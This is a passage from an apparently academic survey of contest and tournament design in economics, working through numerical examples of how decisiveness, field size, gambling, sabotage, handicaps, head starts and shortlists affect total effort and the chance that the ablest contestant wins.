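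The next table gives an example with normally distributed ability and luck, each with a standard deviation of 1, a prize of 1 and an effort cost of e²/2. For four or more contestants, the figures in the last column are Ryvkin and Ortmann's for the one-shot contest, which still apply because all contestants choose the same effort.

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Winner's expected ability | Chance that the ablest wins |
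|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 58% |
| 8 | 0.126 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 46% |
| 16 | 0.078 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 128 | 0.014 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 22% |

The winner's ability is measured in standard deviations above the average. It equals total effort here only because the standard deviation of ability is 1, but with normal distributions and this cost function, the two stay proportional as the field grows, whatever the standard deviation. A leader who wants high total effort and an able winner should therefore admit as many candidates as she can assess. If she also wants each person to work hard, she faces a trade-off, because effort per person falls as the field grows. A designer who must find the single best person in the field also faces a trade-off, because a larger field raises total effort but lowers the chance of finding that person.

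In *Hierarchies and Promotions in Political Institutions*, a more precise assessment reduces the role of luck and so raises both effort and the expected ability of the winner, as it did for the two new colleagues. A wider spread of ability lets the leader find someone more exceptional but reduces effort, because contestants who don't know their own ability respond to differences in ability as they would to luck.

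Since a third contestant improves selection without reducing anyone's effort, a field of two is best only if adding a third is costly. The paper applies this to elections and concludes that voters would usually gain from a third serious candidate. It also finds that as a post becomes more valuable, the best field gets smaller if the leader cares about effort per contestant and larger if she cares about total effort. An outsider could in principle infer which she cares about from how the field size changes with the value of the post.

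The steady growth of total effort depends on assuming normal distributions and quadratic costs. Ryvkin and Drugov (2017), in *Tournaments*, use a more general setting, where total effort can rise, fall or change direction as the field grows. Their finding that effort falls as luck becomes more dispersed is firmer.

### Applicants who know their own ability

Yan assumes that each applicant knows her own ability but not her rivals', and that she can either work hard or not at all. Hard work is easier for abler applicants, so in equilibrium only those above some cut-off in ability work hard. The cut-off determines both the total cost of effort and the average ability of those selected, whatever the details of the selection rule. The designer can move the cut-off by changing how strongly the rule favours hard workers, and the resulting pairs of total cost and average ability all lie on a single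 curve.

Suppose two applicants compete for one place worth 1. Each has a number between 0 (most able) and 1 (least able), with all values equally likely, and working hard reduces her payoff by 0.6 times that number. If only one applicant works hard, she gets the place with probability v. If both or neither do, a coin toss decides. Working hard therefore raises an applicant's chance by v − 0.5 whatever the other does, so she works hard if 0.6 times her number is less than v − 0.5.

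| Lone hard worker wins (v) | Share who work hard | Average cost per applicant | Abler applicant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 33% | 0.033 | 59% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.075 | 65% |
| 90% | 67% | 0.133 | 68% |
| 100% | 83% | 0.208 | 64% |

Up to v = 90%, a more decisive rule induces more work and selects the abler applicant more often. A designer who wants effort has no trade-off in this range, but one who regards effort as a waste, as Yan does, must accept more of it to get better selection. Above 90%, effort continues to rise but selection gets worse, because the rule draws in the weaker applicants and so many people work hard that hard work reveals little about their ability. This is the reverse of the original trade-off, in which a more decisive rule improved selection and reduced effort.

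Yan concludes that selecting well and sparing applicants almost always conflict, but his formula allows for this exception. Raising the cut-off improves selection if the people who newly decide to work are abler than average. Otherwise, it does so only when the greater weight that the rule gives to hard work makes up for this. In the example, even a designer who ignored applicants' welfare would choose v = 90%, and one who cared about it would go lower. However, the result depends on applicants having only two levels of effort to choose from. If they could work any number of hours, the ablest could still distinguish themselves by working longer than everyone else.

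### Contestants who drop out

The case against a fully decisive rule can also arise when all contestants are equally able. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) model a contest with very many entrants, whose measured performance is their output multiplied by luck. They define meritocracy as how accurately the contest ranks performance.

Suppose a quarter of the entrants win prizes worth 1 each, and the cost of effort is its square. If the ranking is perfect, anyone just short of a prize can win one by working slightly harder, so the required effort rises until its cost equals the value of the prize. A quarter of the entrants then exert an effort of 1 and the rest give up, so the average effort is 0.25. If luck affects the ranking enough to keep everyone in, each entrant has a one-in-four chance of a prize and is willing to bear a cost of up to 0.25, which corresponds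 to an effort of 0.5. The average effort is then twice as high, although the entrants are no better or worse off.

More accuracy raises output until people begin to drop out, and lowers it after that. This holds only if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If cost is proportional to effort, the quarter who remain make up exactly for those who leave, and the average is 0.25 in both cases. If each extra unit costs less than the last, perfect accuracy is best.

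The best level of accuracy also depends on the number of prizes. When nearly everyone wins one, only a very accurate ranking gives people a reason to work. Morgan and colleagues find that with rising marginal costs, a single large prize is best only if the contest is almost a pure lottery, since otherwise most people would see no point in taking part.

In *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, the designer still measures effort precisely but adds chance when awarding the prizes. In the same example, the designer could set a bar at an effort of 0.5 and draw the winners by lot from those who clear it. Everyone would clear it, and average effort would again be 0.5. The paper proves that this kind of partial lottery maximises total effort when measurement noise is below a certain level. Above that level, the noise already softens competition enough, and the designer should reward the best performers.

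In *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, the case for a lottery is therefore stronger when measurement is more precise, so being unable to rank proposals precisely is a reason to do without one. But the common justification for lotteries in research funding is that assessors can't reliably rank good proposals. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, awards some of its grants by drawing lots among all proposals above a quality threshold.

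Neither result shows whether chance helps or harms selection, because both assume identical contestants. If applicants differed in ability, a lottery among those who cleared a bar would give them all the same chance of winning, so the gain in effort might come with less able winners.

Morgan and colleagues also consider contestants of unequal ability and divide the effect of greater accuracy on output into three parts. First, some people drop out, which lowers output. Second, those who remain compete harder on average, which raises it. Third, accuracy affects people differently. Those close to the threshold for winning try harder, but the weak are discouraged and the strong can relax, which together lower output by more than the extra effort raises it. The discouragement effect found in two-person contests therefore also appears in a large field.

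Inequality can also favor accurate rankings, because the weakest contestants drop out first and their departure reduces output only slightly. A perfectly accurate ranking can therefore be the best choice at intermediate levels of inequality, whereas in the two-person Tullock contest the fully decisive rule never drew the most effort. If inequality is very great, the strongest contestants reduce their effort so much that perfect accuracy again lowers output, even when cost is proportional to effort. *The limits of meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy, 2022), the journal version, keeps the conclusion that perfect accuracy may be best only in this middle range. Because the weakest leave first, greater accuracy should also give the prizes to abler contestants, so output and selection are likely to conflict at both extremes of inequality but may not conflict in between.

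How much an organisation should measure performance would then depend on whom it has already admitted. Many firms can now track their employees' work electronically in great detail. Morgan and colleagues suggest that a firm with rigorous hiring, whose staff are much alike, may do better to promise not to use these data to rank people, while a firm with a more varied workforce may want to use them. Dutch universities have used a weighted lottery for oversubscribed courses, in which better school grades raise an applicant's chance of a place without guaranteeing it. The lottery's official purpose is fairness, but Morgan and colleagues suggest that it may also keep weaker pupils from giving up and stronger ones from coasting.

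## When a more decisive contest favours the wrong winner

In most of the models so far, the abler contestant won more often under a more decisive rule, even when total effort fell. Contestants in those models could choose only how hard to work. Real contestants can also choose how much risk to take, which contest to enter and whether to hold back a rival. Each of these choices can lead to a less able winner under a decisive rule.

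### Gambling for a promotion

Suppose two employees compete for a promotion, and each can spend the year either on routine work or on a long shot. The employer promotes whoever has the better result, so the rule adds no randomness. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) analyses a contest of this kind, in which effort plays no part.

Employees are either strong or weak. Each knows her own type and the share of strong people in the pool, but not her rival's type. Routine work always gives a strong employee a good result and a weak one a modest result. A long shot ends either in a triumph, which beats any routine result, or in a flop, which loses to any routine result. In the main example, a long shot succeeds 25% of the time for strong employees and 20% of the time for weak ones. A coin toss settles ties.

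If half the pool is strong, a weak employee who does routine work loses to any strong rival and wins half the time against a weak one. Her chance of winning is therefore 25%. A long shot would give her only 20%, so she does routine work. Strong employees do the same. The winner is strong unless both employees are weak, so the contest selects a strong employee 75% of the time.

Suppose the employer recruits from a better university and the share of strong people rises from 59% to 61%. Routine work would now give a weak employee only a 19.5% chance of winning, because she is less likely to meet another weak one. The long shot still gives her 20%, so weak employees start to gamble, and strong employees lose a fifth of their contests against weak ones. The chance that the winner is strong falls from 83.2% to 75.3%. The employer would have to raise the share of strong people to about 71% to get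 back to 83%.

Strong employees may gamble too, mainly to beat each other. Suppose the long shot succeeds 70% of the time for strong employees and 10% for weak ones. Against a strong rival who does routine work, a strong employee wins half the time with routine work and 70% of the time with the long shot. Against a weak rival, routine work always wins, so the long shot lowers her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. She gambles once more than 60% of the pool is strong. As the share of strong employees rises from 59% to 61%, the chance that the winner is strong falls from 83% to 71%. The employer gains nothing when one strong employee wins instead of another, but a strong employee who gambles against a weak one may lose the post to him.

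Adding contestants can make a strong winner less likely, just as improving them can. Suppose a third employee joins the main example, with half the pool strong. With routine work, a weak employee now wins only if both rivals are weak and she is lucky in the draw, which happens one time in twelve, so she gambles. If everyone had kept to routine work, the third employee would have raised the chance of a strong winner from 75% to 87.5%. Instead, it falls to 66.5%. (Hvide and Kristiansen give 48.5% for this case because they count two ways instead of three in which strong and weak employees can meet.) In a very large field, somebody's long shot is almost certain to succeed, so routine work is hopeless and everyone gambles. The winner is then strong only 56% of the time, because strong employees succeed at the long shot only slightly more often than weak ones.

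The harm to selection depends on which gambles are available. When gambling is unattractive, the usual result returns, because everyone does routine work and a strong employee always beats a weak one. With two contestants, this happens if a weak employee's chance of a triumph is less than half the share of weak people in the pool and a strong one's is less than one minus half the share of strong people. At the other extreme, Hvide and Kristiansen note that if contestants could widen the spread of normally distributed results without limit or cost, the weak would do so until the contest became a lottery.

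### Softer competition

Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, give contestants a much wider choice. Each can choose any spread of scores, as long as no score is negative and the average equals their ability. Suppose ability is 2 for a strong contestant and 1 for a weak one. The weak contestant could then pass for a strong one half the time by scoring 2 in half of the contests and 0 in the rest.

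If weak contestants think it worth challenging the strong, chances of winning become proportional to ability. If some score offered more chance of winning per point than others, contestants would crowd towards it until the advantage disappeared. In equilibrium, each extra point therefore adds the same chance, so a contestant whose average score is twice another's wins twice as often. If half of the contestants are strong, and their average score is twice that of the weak, the winner of a single prize is strong two thirds of the time. This is true with two contestants and with eight, although without gambling the figure would rise from 75% to 99.6%.

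The loss is greatest when talent is rare. Suppose only one contestant in ten is strong and fifty compete for one post. Without gambling, the winner would be strong 99.5% of the time, because the field almost always contains someone strong. Gambling lowers this to 18%, and a larger field would not raise it.

Fang and Noe then vary the number of places. Their designer gains one point for each strong contestant who gets a place and loses one for each weak contestant who does. The next table shows their example with eight contestants, each equally likely to be strong or weak.

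| Places | Strong contestants chosen, no gambling | Designer's points, no gambling | Strong contestants chosen, gambling allowed | Designer's points, gambling allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3.96 | 1.92 | 3.96 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4.00 | 0.99 |

Without gambling, the designer would offer four places. With gambling, the designer does best with six, although the sixth goes to a weak contestant about 85% of the time. With five places, a weak contestant who tried only to beat other weak ones would get a place 30% of the time, but one who imitated a strong contestant half the time would get a place 48% of the time. With six places, trying only to beat other weak contestants gives her a 51% chance and imitation gives her 49.5%, so she stops challenging the strong, who then get places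 before any weak contestant does. In the journal version, *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2022) call offering extra places in this way a "Peter principle" policy, after the idea that organisations promote people beyond their competence.

Softer competition helps this designer because more strong contestants win places, although each winner is no more likely to be strong. With four places and gambling, 67% of those chosen are strong, compared with 66% with six places. A designer filling a single post can therefore find a better person by softening the contest only if she does so by leaving out less promising candidates. Fang and Noe prove that once contestants are gambling, adding outsiders who are less likely to be strong makes selection worse, even though one of them might be the best person available.

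But such a designer may lose nothing by softening the competition. She could give the post to the top scorer, or draw lots among the top five. In Fang and Noe's example, the winner is strong 66.7% of the time in both cases, but contestants take smaller risks when there is a draw. Drawing among the top six lowers the figure only to 66.0%, but drawing among the top seven lowers it to 57%. A much less decisive rule can therefore select almost as well, which matters if gambling does other damage, such as volatile investment portfolios or fraud. The designer can also cap scores. A cap at or above the average score of a strong contestant reduces gambling without affecting selection, while a lower cap holds back strong contestants.

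The contest again selects by ability when the strong are so far ahead that the weak give up challenging them. If half the contestants are strong and there is one prize, the strong must be at least three times as able as the weak in a field of two, seven times in a field of three and 255 times in a field of eight. Contestants may also be able to raise their average score through effort, in which case steeply rising costs hold back the strong and narrow the gap. If a given score costs the weak four times as much, the strong reach an average score four times that of the weak when costs rise with the square of the score, but only twice that of the weak when costs rise with the cube.

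Fang and Noe also question how general Hvide and Kristiansen's finding is. A third contestant lowered the chance of a strong winner from 75% to 66.5% when employees had only two options. But when contestants can choose any fair gamble, adding contestants of the same average quality never makes selection worse, and it improves selection until the weak begin to challenge the strong.

Both models assume that safe work reveals who is able. In *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022), by contrast, routine work gives everyone the same result, while an experimental project succeeds more often for talented employees. Employees do not know whether they are talented. Suppose half of them are, and the project succeeds 60% of the time for them and 20% of the time for the rest. An employee who succeeds then has a 75% chance of being talented, and one who fails has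 a 33% chance. For an employee who does routine work, the chance stays at 50%. Risk-taking therefore helps the employer to find talent, though it may reduce output. When promotions are scarce, employees gamble more than is productive. When promotions are plentiful, they avoid worthwhile projects, because a failure would put them behind those who did routine work. Whether an employer should discourage gambling therefore depends partly on how much she could learn from safe work.

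### When the ablest enter another contest

A decisive rule can select only from those who enter. If the alternative to a contest is a fixed salary, abler people have more reason to enter because they are more likely to win. But the alternative may be another contest, as when a lawyer chooses between a New York firm and a smaller one in Peoria, Illinois, each with its own contest for promotion. Morgan, Sisak and Várdy (2015) study this choice between being a big fish in a small pond and a small fish in a big one in *The Ponds Dilemma*.

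In the basic model, a large population chooses between two contests. Performance is ability plus luck, and everyone who performs above a certain standard wins a prize. The standard adjusts until the number of winners equals the number of prizes. People also have personal tastes unrelated to their ability, such as a liking for one city.

Suppose the contests offer prizes of 110 and 100. More people try for the larger prize, which raises the standard there. In the next table, we assume the standard in the richer contest is higher by 0.25 standard deviations of luck. The middling entrant's ability equals the standard of the poorer contest, and the other two entrants' abilities are 2.33 standard deviations of luck above and below it.

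| Entrant | Chance of winning, richer contest | Chance of winning, poorer contest | Average winnings, richer contest | Average winnings, poorer contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very able | 98% | 99% | 107.9 | 99.0 |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Very weak | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The very able prefer the contest with the larger prize because they will almost certainly win in either. People of middling ability prefer the other contest, where the lower standard for winning helps them more than the larger prize would. The very weak will almost certainly lose in either, so they choose largely by taste, and about half of them enter each contest. A larger prize attracts the ablest but drives out people of middling ability. In one of Morgan and colleagues' examples, where ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a 10% larger prize lowers the average ability of a contest's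 entrants to −0.023, compared with 0.020 in the other contest.

More accurate measurement attracts people moderately above the standard and deters those moderately below it. Suppose two contests have the same standard and prize, but the standard deviation of luck is half as large in one. Someone whose ability is above the standard by half the larger standard deviation wins 84% of the time in the more accurate contest and 69% in the other. Someone the same distance below the standard wins 16% and 31% of the time. The ablest people hardly care about accuracy because they expect to win anyway, so an organiser can't attract many more of them by measuring more accurately.

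The very weak also hardly care which contest they enter, so about half of them choose the more accurate one. Morgan and colleagues show that if money matters enough to entrants, fewer than half of the whole population enters that contest. The very weak then make up a larger share of its entrants than of the population. In one example, this makes its average entrant slightly less able than the average entrant in the less accurate contest.

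In another example, the usual result holds when several features vary at once. The more accurate contest pays contestants a slightly higher fee for taking part, but the other offers twice as many prizes, each 10% larger. The more accurate contest attracts only 24% of the population, but their average ability is 0.44, compared with −0.14 in the other contest.

Lower average ability among entrants need not mean less able winners. A contest with larger prizes attracts more of the very able, who are the most likely to win. The reversal also depends on personal tastes. If people care almost only about money and the contests differ only in prize size, nearly everyone in the richer contest is abler than nearly everyone in the poorer one. Sorting by ability also returns when one contest is so unattractive that it has fewer entrants than prizes, because that contest then works like a fixed salary.

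These results assume so many entrants that nobody worries about meeting a particular rival. With few entrants, the two ablest may enter different contests to avoid each other. Suppose two equally able people choose between lottery contests with prizes of 110 and 100, and nobody else enters. If both enter the richer contest, each has an average payoff of 27.5. If they split up, each wins a whole prize with almost no effort. If one is slightly abler, she may enter the other contest, and the organiser of the richer one then cannot select her, however accurate the measurement.

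### When rivals attack the strongest

A salesperson can improve his chance of promotion by selling more or by withholding a lead from a colleague. Münster (2007), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, studies contests in which at least three people know one another's strengths and can sabotage particular rivals. To win, a contestant has to beat all the others, so he gains most by harming whoever is most likely to finish ahead of him.

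Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara would score 10, 8 and 6 on average without sabotage, and that luck adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 to each score. Anna, the ablest, wins 73% of the time. Now suppose each removes a total of 3 points from the others' scores. Ben and Clara each take 2.5 points from Anna and 0.5 from each other, while Anna takes 2.5 from Ben and 0.5 from Clara. Anna loses 5 points, Ben 3 and Clara 1, so all three now average 5 and each wins a third of the time.

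No contestant has a reason to move an attack from one rival to the other, because both rivals are now equally dangerous. If Anna were still ahead, Ben would do better to take a point from her than from Clara. More accurate measurement wouldn't help the organiser, because contestants with equal average scores have the same chance of winning however small a role luck plays.

In Münster's model, this complete levelling requires that each act of sabotage take the same amount off a rival's output, and that its cost depend only on the total amount of sabotage, not on who the victim is. If it becomes harder to do further damage to the same person, the strongest keep part of their lead. Very large gaps can also survive. If Clara averaged 2 instead of 6, the other two would have to lose 14 points between them to be level with her, but total sabotage is only 9 points.

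With only two contestants, sabotage need not favour the weaker one. Each has only one person to attack, and if both have the same costs in a Lazear and Rosen tournament, a small amount of damage helps each of them equally. Their attacks then cancel out, and the stronger contestant keeps her lead. Contestants who don't know who is strongest also know less about whom to attack.

Sabotage can also affect who enters. Münster shows that the ablest person may foresee the attacks and stay out, which guarantees that someone less able wins. Those who work harder also suffer more sabotage, and he suggests this may explain why psychologists sometimes find that victims of workplace bullying are overachievers. An organiser who wants the ablest to enter and win may therefore gain more by preventing sabotage than by ranking people more precisely.

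### Score on the day and lasting ability

The "strongest" contestant can mean the one with the highest score on the day or the one with the highest lasting ability. A decisive rule rewards the highest score. That may be all the organiser of a chess championship wants, because the title is a reward for winning the games. An employer filling a senior post wants someone who will do well in the future, and so needs the score to be evidence of ability. In a research contest, a sponsor who only wants a design can take the best one submitted, but Hvide and Kristiansen point out that the winner often goes on to produce it, in which case the sponsor also needs an able firm.

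A sharper rule can't remove luck from the scores. With a lead of 1 and luck with a standard deviation of 1, as in the first tournament example, the abler candidate wins 76% of the time, and no rule that favours the higher score can do better on the same evidence. If the employer instead averages scores from four days on which luck is independent, the abler candidate wins 92% of the time. Longer assessment also discourages gambling, because separate gambles tend to average out, unless a contestant can stake all four days on the same outcome.

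Luck that contestants cannot control also affects how high a score a designer should require. If ability and luck are normally distributed with the same spread, someone who scores two points above average has, on average, ability only one point above average. Fang and Noe recount that Edward Lazear, in a 2004 analysis of the Peter principle, concluded that an employer should therefore require a higher score for promotion. Fang and Noe reach the opposite conclusion when contestants choose how much risk to take, because requiring a higher score encourages them to gamble more.

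Even without gambling, very selective contests can choose less able people than moderately selective ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, show that average skill among survivors can first rise and then fall as selection continues, although skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Rare but enormous strokes of luck can produce a similar pattern in a single contest. Suppose that half of 1,000 people have an ability of 1 and the rest an ability of 0. Five people in each group receive windfalls of at least 50 points, and everyone else's score equals their ability. Of the top 500 scorers, 99% have the higher ability, but only half of the top ten do, because the top ten are the people who received windfalls.

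A more decisive contest does not favour the wrong winner when luck is normally distributed, because a higher score then always indicates higher expected ability. A designer who selects only the top scorers therefore needs to know what produces extreme scores in her field. A fund manager can top the rankings with one large bet, and an AI developer might reach the frontier sooner by cutting corners on safety. A rule that rewards only the highest score would treat either result as evidence of strength.

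## Handicaps, stages and shortlists as a second instrument

So far the designer has applied one rule to everybody and adjusted only how decisive it is. With w = 0.5, the most effort she could get was 0.416, and Anna then won 72% of the time. The highest chance of winning she could give Anna was 75%, and effort was then 0.375. Real designers can also weight the scores, hold several rounds or limit who may enter. The question is whether any of these gives them more effort without making the strongest contestant less likely to win.

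### Levelling the contest

The simplest handicap multiplies one contestant's effort by a fixed number. Fu and Wu (2018), in *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, mention several kinds of such favouritism, including governments that prefer small firms in procurement and employers who prefer insiders when filling a vacancy. To find the best handicap, they let the designer choose each contestant's chance of winning, then work back to the weights that produce those chances.

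This approach also shows why total effort no longer falls at high r. Multiplying Anna's effort by a constant doesn't change how much a 1% increase in it improves her odds, so the earlier first-order conditions still hold and total effort is (1 + w) × r × p(1 − p), as before. But the designer can hold p at one half for any r by counting each unit of Anna's effort as w units. Total effort is then (1 + w)r/4, which grows steadily until r = 2. This is the reason for Ewerhart's result that, with the best handicap, a higher r always draws more effort.

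With w = 0.5, this gives total effort of 0.75 at r = 2, as does the all-pay auction. Ben will spend at most 0.5, and Anna now has to spend 1 to match that, which is what the post is worth to her. She draws her effort between 0 and 1 and he draws his between 0 and 0.5, so their averages are 0.5 and 0.25. Total effort is twice the 0.375 of the ordinary all-pay auction, but Anna's chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) calls the weight that exactly offsets the stronger contestant's advantage the "fair bias" and confirms that it maximises total effort.

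The designer can also level the contest only partly, or favour the stronger contestant. The table shows the all-pay auction with w = 0.5.

| Each unit of Anna's effort counts as | Anna wins | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.188 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.375 |

Down to a weight of 0.5, total effort equals 1.5 times Ben's chance of winning, so each percentage point added to the stronger contestant's chance lowers total effort by 0.015. The trade-off is the same between the peak and r = 2 in the contest without a handicap. For this pair, then, the handicap lets the designer take the same trade-off further. Handicapping beyond full levelling reduces both total effort and the stronger contestant's chance of winning.

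The handicap does draw more effort than less decisive rules that give Anna the same chance of winning. She also wins 67% of the time in an ordinary lottery contest, but total effort there is only 0.333, compared with 0.5 in the third row. When the contestants are very unequal, a handicap can beat even the best rule without one. With w = 0.2, that rule drew 0.167 and Anna won 82% of the time. An all-pay auction that counts her effort at 57% gives her the same chance and draws 0.211, about a quarter more. A designer who wants effort and can use handicaps should therefore make the rule fully decisive and use the handicap, rather than luck, to give the weaker contestant a reason to try.

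To do this she has to know who is stronger and by how much. If she halves Ben's effort by mistake, she gets the first row of the table, where total effort is half that of the ordinary all-pay auction. Not knowing who is stronger is less of an obstacle than it looks. Suppose she knows only that one of them values the post twice as much as the other, and tosses a coin before the contest to decide whose effort to halve. Total effort then averages 0.469 and Anna wins 69% of the time. This combination is again on the line.

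A party that wants a good candidate and a cheap primary would favour Anna, since the first row is better than the second in both respects. At the extreme, the party would give her the nomination without a contest, but if it knew enough to do that, it would not need a primary.

Levelling may not be best for a sponsor who cares only about the winner's effort. Deng and colleagues consider two equally able contestants who don't know what the prize is worth. Suppose it is worth 10 or 1 with equal probability. If the sponsor tells both contestants the value, the winner's effort averages 3.67. If she tells only one, and counts only half of that contestant's effort when choosing the winner, the average rises to 3.75, although total effort falls from 5.5 to 5.

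### Head starts and barred favourites

Instead of multiplying efforts, a designer can require the favourite to win by a margin. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) analyses a rule under which the strongest contestant wins only if her effort exceeds everyone else's by a set amount, which in effect gives her rivals a head start. Suppose Anna values the prize at 1, Ben values it at 0.5, and the margin is 0.4. Anna adds 0.4 to the effort she would otherwise have made, Ben behaves as before, and their chances of winning stay at 75% and 25%. Total effort rises from 0.375 to 0.775. As the margin approaches 0.5, total effort approaches 0.875, because the head start takes away almost all of the payoff Anna would get without it.

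This produces more effort than the levelled contest and selects the strongest contestant more often. A multiplicative handicap makes every unit of Anna's effort less productive, so she loses the prize more often, whereas the margin requires a fixed amount of effort from her before she can win. Fu and Wu find that head starts have no such advantage in lottery contests, where the best rule for a broad class of aims doesn't use them.

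Gale and Stegeman also describe a cruder rule that achieves both aims completely. The designer promises Anna the prize if her effort reaches a threshold just under 1, and otherwise gives it to a randomly chosen rival. Anna meets the threshold and always wins, and her rivals make no effort. Their designer is a politician who collects money from lobbyists, and they point out that this arrangement would look like a bribe.

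To set either rule, the designer has to know what the prize is worth to Anna. Suppose the designer believes it is worth 1 to her when it is really worth 0.9. If the bar is 0.99, Anna gives up, the prize goes to someone else and total effort is zero. With a head start of 0.49, the same mistake does less harm. Anna stays out 18% of the time but still wins 63% of the contests, and total effort is about 0.66.

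Barring the favourite is a blunter way of encouraging the others. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, showed that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude those who value the favour most. Suppose Clara joins Anna and Ben, and the prize is worth 1 to Anna and 0.5 to each of the others. If Clara stays out of the all-pay auction, total effort is 0.375, as before. If the designer bars Anna, Ben and Clara are evenly matched and together spend 0.5, the full value of the prize to either of them. Barring Anna therefore raises total effort by a third, but it also prevents the strongest contestant from winning.

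With all three in the contest, total effort can differ from 0.375, because Ben and Clara value the prize equally and there is more than one equilibrium. If Ben and Clara both compete and behave alike, total effort is about 0.362 and Anna wins 72% of the time. Gale and Stegeman note that total effort in every equilibrium is below the second-highest valuation, here 0.5, so barring Anna always raises effort.

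The result also depends on the valuations and the type of contest. If Clara valued the prize at 0.4, barring Anna would lower total effort from 0.375 to 0.36. In a lottery contest with the original valuations, the three contestants exert a total effort of 0.4 and Anna wins 60% of the time, but barring her lowers the total to 0.25. Gale and Stegeman prove that a designer who can set a head start should never bar the strongest contestant, because the head start draws more effort than barring her would.

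### Favouring the early leader

The instruments discussed so far are meant to raise effort, and using them requires knowing in advance who is strong. Designers who want better selection usually lack that knowledge, but they may have results from an earlier round. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) builds on Margaret Meyer's 1991 article *Learning from Coarse Information*, which showed that an employer who sees only who did better, not by how much, should favour the winners of early rounds in later ones.

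To see why, suppose that Anna's ability exceeds Ben's by 1, that neither of them knows who is abler, and that the luck of each has a standard deviation of 1 every year. As before, Anna does better in any one year 76% of the time. A second year doesn't improve her chance of winning if the employer treats the two years alike. Anna wins both years 58% of the time and they win one each 36% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, her overall chance is still 76%.

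Now the employer adds 1.15 points to the second-year score of whoever won the first year, and promotes the winner of the second. Anna's chance rises to 82%. It would have been 84% if the employer had seen the actual scores and averaged them, so the bonus recovers most of the accuracy lost by using only rankings. The bonus changes the result only when the first-year winner loses the second year by less than 1.15 points, and a ranking that close is weak evidence of ability.

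The bonus also raises total effort. If the post is worth 1 and an effort of e in either year costs e²/2, Anna and Ben's combined effort over the two years is 0.44 without the bonus and 0.48 with it. They work less in the second year, because the bonus makes a near-tie less likely, but their extra effort in the first year more than makes up for this. Drugov and colleagues observe that nobody would work in the first year if only the second counted. They also show that when the contestants don't know who is abler and the gap in ability is very small, the bonus that is best for selection also draws the most effort.

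The contestants may know more than the employer. Drugov and colleagues find that if both believe Anna is probably abler, but the employer can't tell them apart, the prospect of a bonus makes Anna work harder than Ben in the first year. An early win is then better evidence of ability, which strengthens the case for rewarding it.

The employer doesn't need to know who is more able, but she needs some idea of how large a bonus to give. In an earlier version, *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard* (2022), Drugov, Meyer and Möller found that when luck dominates, the best bonus hardly changes with the ratio of ability to luck. The bonus of 1.15 is 0.82 standard deviations of the difference between the two contestants' luck. If the gap in ability shrank almost to nothing, the best bonus would still be 0.80 standard deviations.

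In this last case, where luck decides nearly everything, the winner of the first year is hardly more likely to be the abler contestant, yet with the best bonus she gets the post 79% of the time. The employer loses nothing by this, because the second year is equally uninformative, but one lucky year can determine a contestant's career. If luck is normally distributed, someone who is lucky early and unlucky late does better than someone with the same luck in the opposite order.

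Drugov and colleagues also consider a contestant whose background gives him a known advantage in the first round. Winning without that advantage is stronger evidence of ability, so it deserves a larger bonus. They find that if the contestants are not too unequal, letting the bonus depend on background improves selection and makes the advantaged contestant less likely to win in the end, partly because his opponent tries harder.

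### Selling places and drawing up shortlists

A sponsor of research may be able to admit only a few contestants. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, study innovators with different costs and ask how a sponsor can select the best of them by auctioning entry. An auction is attractive because the innovators know their own costs and the sponsor doesn't.

Suppose three firms value a prize at 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and an auction decides which two will compete for it in a lottery contest. Competing against the strongest firm is worth 0.056 to the second and 0.033 to the third, so the second can outbid the third for a place. If the auction admits the two strongest firms, total effort is 0.333 and the strongest wins 67% of the time. If the two places were filled at random, total effort would average 0.28 and the strongest firm would win 46% of the time, because it would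 sometimes be left out. With the number of places fixed, auctioning them raises total effort and the strongest firm's chance of winning.

If all three contestants competed, total effort would be 0.364 and the strongest would win 64% of the time. Limiting the field to the best two raises the strongest contestant's chance of winning by 3 percentage points but reduces total effort by 8%.

The auction works well here because each firm knows whom it would face. In practice, a firm has to guess who else will get in before it can decide what to bid, because a place is worth more against weak opponents than against strong ones. If the sponsor publishes the bids, rivals may also learn from them how strong a firm is. A small firm with a good idea may not have the cash to bid enough for a place.

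With a shortlist, the designer picks the finalists herself. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which each entrant knows her own ability and the designer can rank all the entrants by ability beforehand. The finalists learn the ability of the best entrant left off the list, then choose how well to perform, and the best performance wins. The paper is motivated by platforms such as Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, that receive more entries than they can easily assess because AI coding tools have made entries easy to produce.

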